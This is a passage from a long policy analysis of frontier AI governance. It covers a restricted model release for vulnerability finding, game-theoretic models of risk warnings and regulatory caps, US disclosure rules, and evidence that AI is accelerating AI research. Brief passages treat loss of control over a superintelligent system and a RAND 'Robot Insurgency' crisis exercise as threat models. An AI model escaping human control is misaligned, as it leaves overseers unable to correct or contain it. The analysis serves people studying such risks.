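The argument is most convincing on when to test models. A company that checks a model only before releasing it may already have let an unsafe system help build the next one. But this is mainly a reason to test models before using them internally. Releasing a model sooner makes internal use safer only if outsiders find its faults and the company acts on them in time. The AI Futures Project calls its recommendation tentative.

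### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose a limited release for Claude Mythos Preview, but the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic should have released the model to everyone soon after training it. In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

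An attacker with the model could have looked for the same flaws. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to help them secure their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

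Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime. Mondaq's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reported that by June Anthropic was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

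AI Frontiers had similarly suggested in 2025 using the months between a model's completion and its release as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could fix weaknesses before attackers got the same tools. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for holding the model back. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

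Anthropic's announcement was a warning, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had built a very capable model. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving security professionals access to its models. Ding points out that this programme had existed since February and that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

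Ding models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and can prove it. If the laboratory issues a warning, defenders respond, for example by repairing vulnerable software. The warning also gives rivals indirect evidence of how advanced the laboratory is, because advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often. A rival may therefore suspect that it is falling behind and speed up its research.

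Suppose 60 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, so q = 0.6. The rival gains by speeding up if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other laboratory is advanced. This threshold, u, takes into account that the rival would also suffer in an accident. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and a less advanced one loses 1. A warning is worth 1.4 to the laboratory that issues it, but preparing one reduces the laboratory's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5.

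Let x be the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. A laboratory issues the warning if the cost is below 1.4 minus its expected loss, so the share that warn is

(1.4 − 2x) / 5 for advanced laboratories, and (1.4 − x) / 5 for the others.

If the rival never reacted, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often, and 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced ones. The rival would then do better to speed up. But if it always sped up after a warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by warning, so it would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would have no reason to react.

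The only stable outcome lies between these extremes. The rival must speed up just often enough for exactly 40 percent of warnings to come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent. Writing b for the benefit of a warning, and K₁ and K₂ for the losses of advanced and less advanced laboratories, Ding's formula is

x = b / [K₁ + (1 − q) × u × (K₁ − K₂) / (q − u)] = 1.4 / (2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

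The rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Among advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding, 8 percent warn anyone, compared with 18 percent of other laboratories with one. The rival would learn the most from the advanced laboratories' findings, but these laboratories are the most likely to hide them.

The reaction depends on the rival believing it can still catch up. News of too large a lead would discourage the rival instead. Real warnings can also reveal more than Ding's do. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test scores along with its warning, so competitors did not have to guess how capable the model was.

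### Why rewarding warnings can backfire

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them. In the model, a subsidy raises the benefit of warning and increases both the number of warnings and the rival's response. The last column of this table uses two figures from Ding's numerical example, in which a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4.

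| Benefit of a warning | Dangerous findings that lead to a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Warnings from advanced laboratories | Average change in accident risk per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12% | 50% | 40% | Falls by 0.12 points |
| 2.1 | 18% | 75% | 40% | None |
| 2.8 | 24% | 100% | 40% | Rises by 0.24 points |

A higher reward leads more of the advanced laboratories to issue warnings, which would make each warning stronger evidence of progress. The rival therefore speeds up more often, which discourages some advanced laboratories from warning until their share of warnings returns to 40 percent. An official who looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up. The share stays exactly constant only because the model has a single threshold for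 speeding up. If rivals had different thresholds, the share would rise somewhat.

A small subsidy can still help. With these figures, accident risk is lowest when the benefit of a warning is 1.05, and the rival then speeds up after 37.5 percent of warnings. But if the benefit falls below 1, a second outcome becomes possible in which no laboratory warns, because each expects any warning to set off a race.

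Ding also shows that warnings reduce accident risk whenever preventing the accident is the laboratory's only reason to issue them. Such a laboratory would keep quiet if it expected the harm from its rival's response to outweigh the good done by defenders. This conclusion no longer follows if the laboratory also benefits from warning in other ways, such as through publicity. Altman's complaint therefore matters even though Mythos Preview's discoveries were real. If Anthropic gained customers or prestige from the announcement, its decision to warn is weaker evidence that the warning made people safer.

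### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose the laboratory can instead warn defenders privately. A private warning is worth 1.2 to the laboratory instead of 1.4, because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will go public only if the extra 0.2 makes up for its expected loss of 2x. The rival therefore speeds up after only 10 percent of public warnings, because if it did so more often, every advanced laboratory would warn defenders privately.

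When laboratories can report either publicly or confidentially, about half of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. The share of dangerous findings that reach defenders rises from 12 to about 25 percent, and there is much less racing. In Ding's own numerical example, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The confidential reports must not leak, and defenders must be able to act on them without revealing their source.

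The same reasoning makes compulsory public warnings look risky. If the law required laboratories to publish every dangerous finding, 60 percent of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every one. With the figures in the table, each report would raise the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point overall. A compulsory private report that was just as useful to defenders would lower it by 3 points.

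### Who learns what under the law

American rules differ in who receives the information and when:

| Rule | Who learns | What they get | When | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Everyone | A report on catastrophic risks, the tests and the role of outside evaluators | Before public release | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Everyone | The same kind of report | Before public release, from 2027 | Yes |
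| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | Access to the model itself | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | No |

According to the AI Futures Project, the SB 53 duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a public report probably does little to speed up rivals, since they can soon test the released model themselves. For the same reason, it gives defenders little time to prepare. The AI Futures Project also worries that such requirements could delay releases while companies keep using their models internally.

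The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) works more like Ding's confidential channel. Developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough for special treatment, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests. Developers can then give agencies early access to the model under confidentiality rules and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. A separate clearinghouse is to check for software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs.

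Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft provided for 90 days of access. A month is probably enough to test a model, but repairing all the flaws found could take much longer. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

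The government has sometimes gone beyond voluntary access. According to the AI Futures Project, the government used export controls to delay the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable and also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The uncertainty about sharing also affects other countries' defences, because the European Commission had reached its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

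Confidential access keeps information from rivals, but an unpublished framework also prevents the public from judging how the government uses that access. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. The 30-day period also begins only when a company plans to share a model. AI Frontiers proposes extending government testing to earlier stages of development, so that officials could examine models that companies use only for their own research. Rivals would learn little from such tests, but unless somebody published the results, only the small group of executives and officials that Kokotajlo worries about would know about the most powerful systems.

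## The case for preparations that do not depend on a forecast

A government that guards a secret lead is betting that its secrets will last, and one that negotiates a slowdown is betting that safety researchers can use the extra time. Some researchers think governments should first pay for measures that help in either case. Planners call these no-regrets measures, meaning they are worth their cost in every future the planners consider. For example, training hospital laboratories to spot an unfamiliar virus helps whether the virus comes from an attacker with an AI model, an accident or an animal.

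*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six possible types of American strategy and ends with several no-regret steps the country could start on. Few measures are strictly no-regret, so most proposals use a weaker standard. IFP, for instance, wants measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own development.

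### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. They worry about how states will act if they expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their model is the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable once each superpower had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, because neither then had much to gain from striking first.

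Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons soon after they appear. A rival would then gain less from an attack, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the RAND paper, lists the measures. The government would harden, duplicate and disperse AI infrastructure and protect key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses abroad. Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on a rival's data centres because these could start the war they want to avoid.

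The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that the US government harden data centres by designating them as critical infrastructure, setting minimum standards for their physical and computer security, and making it easier to build more of them, so that losing one matters less.

Resilience may also help a country compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become normal and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with them could become decisive over time.

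### Radical Optionality

Rideout is mainly about war between states. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is more about whether a government will be able to regulate AI competently when it needs to. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the institutions, legal powers and sources of information that regulation would require.

They reject leaving AI to the market, because competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety and the worst harms would fall on other people. They also reject the precautionary principle, under which governments would restrict AI until developers showed it was safe. Such restrictions could drive developers abroad, and the principle gives officials little guidance on what to restrict when nobody knows what the danger is. They argue for acting now because institutions take a long time to build. A government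 that waits until the danger is obvious will have to hire experts and write definitions during a crisis.

| What the government would build now | What it could do later |
|---|---|
| Reporting requirements and powers to gather information | Notice a dangerous trend and judge how serious it is |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hear about risks that a company has not reported |
| Secure channels to allied governments | Compare evidence and act together |
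| Legal definitions that regulators can update | Change the rules without waiting for a new statute |
| Staff and methods for testing models before release | Make testing compulsory, if it is not already |
| Voluntary security standards for model weights | Tighten security quickly, from an agreed starting point |

Winter and Bullock say that these preparations would place only a negligible burden on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That is believable for whistleblower protection and channels to allies, but less so for compulsory testing, which could delay releases. Their institute, LawAI, accepts that some safety measures slow innovation and makes the claim only for a particular class of policies.

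IFP's list of 23 measures overlaps with theirs and is more specific. It includes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, as well as spending on defences against cyberattacks and disease.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

A government with these powers would still have to decide how to use them. A company usually learns about a new technology's dangers before the government does, because it runs the experiments and sees the near misses. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how to regulate such a company when development cannot be undone and the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how much harm to other people it takes into account. The regulator knows only that the company is at least as well informed as the regulator and more willing to take risks than society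 is.

In a simple example, a company has built one AI system and may build a stronger one. If the stronger system is safe, society and the company each gain 10. If it is dangerous, society loses 30, but the company counts only a tenth of that as its own loss. Everyone initially puts the chance of danger at 40 percent. Going ahead benefits society only if that chance is below 25 percent, but the company would go ahead at anything up to 77 percent.

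The government now tests the first system, which has a 60 percent chance of passing if the stronger system would be safe and a 10 percent chance if it would be dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance that the stronger system would be dangerous from 40 to 10 percent, and a fail raises it to 60 percent.

The regulator could forbid the stronger system, allow it, tax it, or allow it only after it passes a test. It sets the tax at 5, assuming that the company counts a third of the harm. If that were true, the tax would give the company the same 25 percent threshold as society. The assumption is wrong, and even with the tax this company will still go ahead at up to 38 percent.

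The company may also learn something in private. In the table, "a little" means that after a failed test, the company's own experiments prove the danger 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, its estimate of the probability of danger falls from 60 to 33 percent. The numbers are society's average payoffs, excluding the tax, which only transfers money.

| Policy | Company learns nothing more | Company learns a little | Company learns the truth | Lowest of the three |
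|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap that forbids the stronger system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed cap that allows it | −6 | 1.2 | 6 | −6 |
| Fixed tax of 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Cap that rises only after a pass | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The moving cap has the best guaranteed result. Under the tax, society does worse when the company learns a little than when it learns nothing. A company whose estimate has fallen to 33 percent pays the tax and builds, although society would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They think it is likely when disasters are rare and extreme, because each month without one makes the company slightly more confident.

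The guarantee has a drawback, shown in the third column. The moving cap blocks safe systems whose predecessors failed the government's test. Under the tax, a company that knew which systems were safe would build all of them, including these.

A tax of 6.75 would match or beat the moving cap in all three columns, but only for a company that counts exactly a tenth of the harm. Under the same tax, a company that counted a third would stop at any risk above 16 percent, even when society would gain from going ahead. The cap is useful because the regulator can set it without knowing what the company cares about.

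### Why the cap gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo's general proof starts from the possibility that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than letting the regulator choose the level of development directly, using its own evidence. This puts an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee.

The regulator then sets the cap at the level it would have chosen under direct control, and neither taxes nor subsidises development below it. If the company develops up to the cap, society gets the same result as under direct control. If the company stops earlier, it must have found bad news, and news bad enough to stop a company that likes risk would also have stopped society. The company's private knowledge can therefore only help, so the cap guarantees as much as any policy could.

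"Robust" here means having the best worst case across every way the company might learn and every attitude to risk it might have. This definition is narrower than the one used in robust decision making (RDM), where a strategy has to do acceptably well in many futures.

Among robust policies, only the moving cap is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. Suppose the regulator also promised the company a bonus for developing all the way up to the cap. The worst case would be just as good, but the regulator would later want to cancel the bonus, because a company without one stops sooner when it finds bad news. The company could foresee this and would not believe the promise. Without a bonus or a tax, the regulator has nothing to cancel. If the company reaches the cap, the regulator cannot tell whether the company is justifiably confident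 or only weakly optimistic, so it leaves the cap in place until the regulator's own evidence changes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the cap to American drug trials, in which a company may give a new drug to more people as the evidence improves. They also use an example with a tax to show how much can go wrong without a firm limit. Society scores 2 on a standard scale of risk aversion. The worst-case loss levels off as the technology advances if the company scores 1.6, but grows without bound if it scores 1.4.

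That model does not include time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add it because people can learn about a technology either by developing it further or by waiting to see what happens. The best policy is then a cap for each date, which limits how fast the company can advance and changes with the evidence. This policy is again robust, and it is the only robust policy that is time-consistent. The result also holds if waiting gives safety researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits for AI should be, and in hindsight they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature.

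### A planner who knows the odds

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar policy from very different assumptions. Their planner knows the chance of a disaster and how quickly one would become apparent, and maximises expected value.

In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster strikes, some of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike. After t years without one, the probability is

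μ(t) = μ₀ × exp(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀ × exp(−λt)).

In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming (μ₀) is 20 percent and its yearly arrival rate (λ) is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The planner begins with the industries where a disaster would do least harm, and adoption speeds up as the probability falls. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

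A better technology should spread more slowly because faster improvement also makes a disaster worse, and a planner who expects enormous benefits later loses little by waiting a few years for them.

This planner can use taxes because it knows how much harm each industry would cause and how much of that harm companies take into account. With less information, it might have to ban the most dangerous uses until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that nobody knows the right values for most of their model's parameters, which makes Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach attractive.

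Both approaches favour going gradually, and their agreement is a better reason to do so than either model alone. But Acemoglu and Lensman model how AI spreads through an economy over decades. In an 18-month takeoff, the absence of a disaster would lower the estimated probability of one only from 20 to about 19 percent under their formula. A regulator who had to decide that quickly could learn almost nothing from that absence and would need tests.

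### Costs, and help for racers

*Analytical Evaluation Report* disputes RAND's description of Rideout as relatively cheap. Spreading data centres out makes computing less efficient, and hardening them takes money and engineers away from research. New agencies might also slow the government's response by adding layers of approval.

Winter and Bullock would reply that if AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth the money. That test is too generous. Nearly every expense would pass it, so it wouldn't help a government decide what to buy first, and new powers have drawbacks besides their price. IFP is more careful, ruling out measures that would create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused or would systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

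A bigger problem is that some preparations help one side race. The extra data centres that American Security Project wants as backups could also be used to train stronger models. Seven of IFP's 23 measures are meant to extend the American lead, including tighter controls on chips and more electricity for data centres. IFP says this would give the United States more time and bargaining power to manage the risks. This repeats the argument for a lead, which works only if the country uses the time for safety. If China responds by racing harder, the United States may well regret these measures. Defences against disease, research on verification and better-staffed testing bodies carry much less of this risk, so the term "no-regrets" fits them better.

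Even purely defensive steps could alarm a rival. *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that Beijing might see hardened data centres as preparation for a confrontation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which might make the defensive purpose easier to believe.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience helps people recover from a disaster, but they may not be able to recover from losing control of a superintelligent system. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that if AI improves itself very quickly, a country that survives the transition may still never be able to catch up with its rivals.

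RAND has run exercises on a crisis of this kind, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed plan, all in place before the crisis. These would help against a system that people could still contain.

Frelinger and Mueller can answer that their strategy is meant to prevent a war and keep options open, which is worth doing even if it doesn't solve every problem. Winter and Bullock can point out that a government with testers and flexible powers could stop a dangerous project before anyone lost control of it. Both replies are fair, but the second depends on the government using its powers in time, so the government also needs some limit on development that takes effect before anyone loses control.

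### Late evidence

A cap that follows the evidence works only if the evidence is reliable and arrives in time. In the example, if the test result arrives after the company has to decide, the guaranteed 2.4 is no longer available. The regulator must then either forbid the stronger system, for a payoff of 0, or allow it and risk −6.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem covers a regulator who sees everything later than the company does. The moving cap still gives the best guarantee available, but that guarantee may be poor. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that when a regulator learns slowly, policies without a firm limit can go so badly wrong that a very uncertain regulator would want a limit anyway, so insisting on a cap gives up little. The timing of the evidence still matters, because late good news causes delay, while late bad news may arrive after the company has already passed the level at which society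 would have stopped.

They also accept that AI is harder to learn about than drugs. Nobody knows how much tests on the next generation of models will reveal about later ones, so regulators may have to pay for research that would not otherwise happen. The reporting rules and testing staff in Radical Optionality would help with this, and would have to exist before the cap.

### Rivals abroad

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination for later work, and a foreign rival can reverse their result. Suppose a company abroad will build the stronger system whatever the home country does, the company's country keeps the benefits, and a disaster would hurt everyone. Forbidding the system at home then gives an average payoff of −12 instead of 0, because the home country bears the risk and gets none of the gains. If a second builder would add no further danger, allowing the system gives −6,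 so the home country does better by building it too.

Supporters of preparation have two replies. The first is that Rideout's countermeasures are meant for a world where rivals do not hold back, though they are designed to counter weapons and would do little about a foreign system that nobody controlled. The second is that IFP would also prepare for a cap that binds both countries. It wants industry and government to develop ways to verify what computing power is used for, build a data centre that inspectors can fully check, and give intelligence agencies their own means of monitoring computing abroad.

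Both replies depend on seeing what a rival is doing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* finds a contradiction here, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expect a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. Both views are reasonable because the two tasks differ. An army has to test and deploy a new weapon, which gives spies and satellites something to find, while a laboratory can use a model to build its successor without anything leaving the building.

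## How quickly AI speeds up its own development

A three-month lead covers a twentieth of a five-year takeoff, a sixth of an 18-month one (Gan's starting assumption) and half of a six-month one. A short takeoff therefore makes a secret lead more valuable but leaves the leader less time to use it for safety work. A short takeoff is even worse for a negotiated slowdown, because a law or treaty that takes a year to arrange would come too late for a nine-month takeoff.

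Preparations avoid this problem only if governments finish them in time. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of frontier laboratories expect. If the takeoff lasted several years, governments would have time to correct mistakes.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions about takeoff. One is how soon AI will do all the work of AI research, and the other is whether progress will then keep accelerating without extra chips. There is much more evidence on the first question.

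### Longer tasks

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If time horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

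The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation, allowing for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

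Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, so this criticism applies mainly to the older part of the trend.

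It is less clear whether the trend extends to work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can train models more easily in those fields because they can check answers automatically.

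### Choosing experiments

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always the same one, wrote and ran the code, so the model under test could not raise its score by programming better. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison.

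Jaffe and Sherburn compared the computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 20 hours where the expert needed 40 would have a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage could be small. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

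The quality of the models' final results, however, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have rapidly become better at reaching a good result with little compute, which has the same effect as owning more chips. They have improved more slowly at beating the best human result, which may matter more late in a takeoff. The tasks also gave quick feedback on problems chosen by others, while a laboratory must choose its own problems and may wait weeks for a large training run.

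Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a step they call naive, and the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

### What models still do badly

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

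On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. This could slow a takeoff considerably, because a system can't improve its successor unless it can tell which of two results is better.

OpenAI's internal data are similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their time horizon on that work is at most a few hours, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests.

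*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80 percent success rate. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, which matters more for takeoff speed. If that continues, automation of whole research projects could be years away, but four months is a short record.

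### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Tests on individual tasks cannot show how much faster a whole company is advancing. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 trying to measure that company-wide speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

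METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered that estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

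Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling in the rate of capability growth is real. That rate is the sum of the growth rates of software and of the computing power used for training. If software supplied half the earlier growth and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If software supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

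Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research:

research effort = √(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays fixed, making research two to three times as productive takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, although people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

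Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If software supplied nearly all the earlier growth, then doubling its pace would be enough, and the initial increase in labour would be closer to fourfold than ninefold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. A rule with that threshold, such as California's SB 53, can therefore miss very capable models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

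### Whether the acceleration would continue

Suppose a company doubles its software's efficiency in six months. The total time for ten doublings, including this one, depends on whether each takes more or less time than the one before.

| Length of each doubling | First two doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the previous one | 10.8 months | 27 months |
| The same as the previous one | 12 months | 60 months |
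| 110% of the previous one | 12.6 months | 96 months |

After two doublings, the fast and slow cases are less than two months apart. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is far too imprecise to distinguish between them.

People who predict a fast takeoff think better models would do more research, which would produce still better models. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns had yet appeared.

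Recent models increased research labour much more than Davidson had expected. The doubling of overall speed also counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, when AI has made labour plentiful and researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson therefore sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. This seems right, because one year of faster progress cannot show how far the acceleration will go.

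Another possible limit is that some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Progress would then slow if a company could not enlarge its runs. In a later essay, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this effect is probably small. Companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in training runs to have inflated the measurements much.

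Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. At the upper end, three years of progress could happen in one, which is fast enough to outpace most legislation.

### Slow experiments and noisy search

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that greater intelligence can speed up discovery only so far. In his model, researchers test hypotheses one at a time, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. A researcher with intelligence β picks the best hypothesis with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. The chance of a productive choice is

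β + (1 − β) × r.

If half the hypotheses are productive, an AI with β = 0.9 has a 0.95 chance of success and a person with β = 0.1 has a 0.55 chance, so the AI makes discoveries 1.7 times as fast. If only one in ten is productive, the AI is 4.8 times as fast. This ratio rises toward a limit of 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer. Intelligence therefore helps most in a noisy search, where most ideas lead nowhere.

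But choosing experiments better doesn't make each one run faster. In Luuk's simulations, even with perfect choices, finishing took 902 units of time when experiments were slow, compared with 9.4 when each one ran 100 times faster.

The ceiling of 9 depends on the β assumed for human researchers, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. In the model, greater intelligence also cannot shorten a test, although a good researcher may find a quicker experiment that answers the same question.

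Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. A long training run is the closest equivalent there to a slow physical experiment. If a run takes three months, even a brilliant AI may have to wait for the result, unless it can learn the same thing from a smaller run. The argument is stronger after takeoff. A country with superintelligence might still need years to test and build new weapons, which would make a lead of a few months less decisive than Aschenbrenner expects.

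### What happens inside the companies

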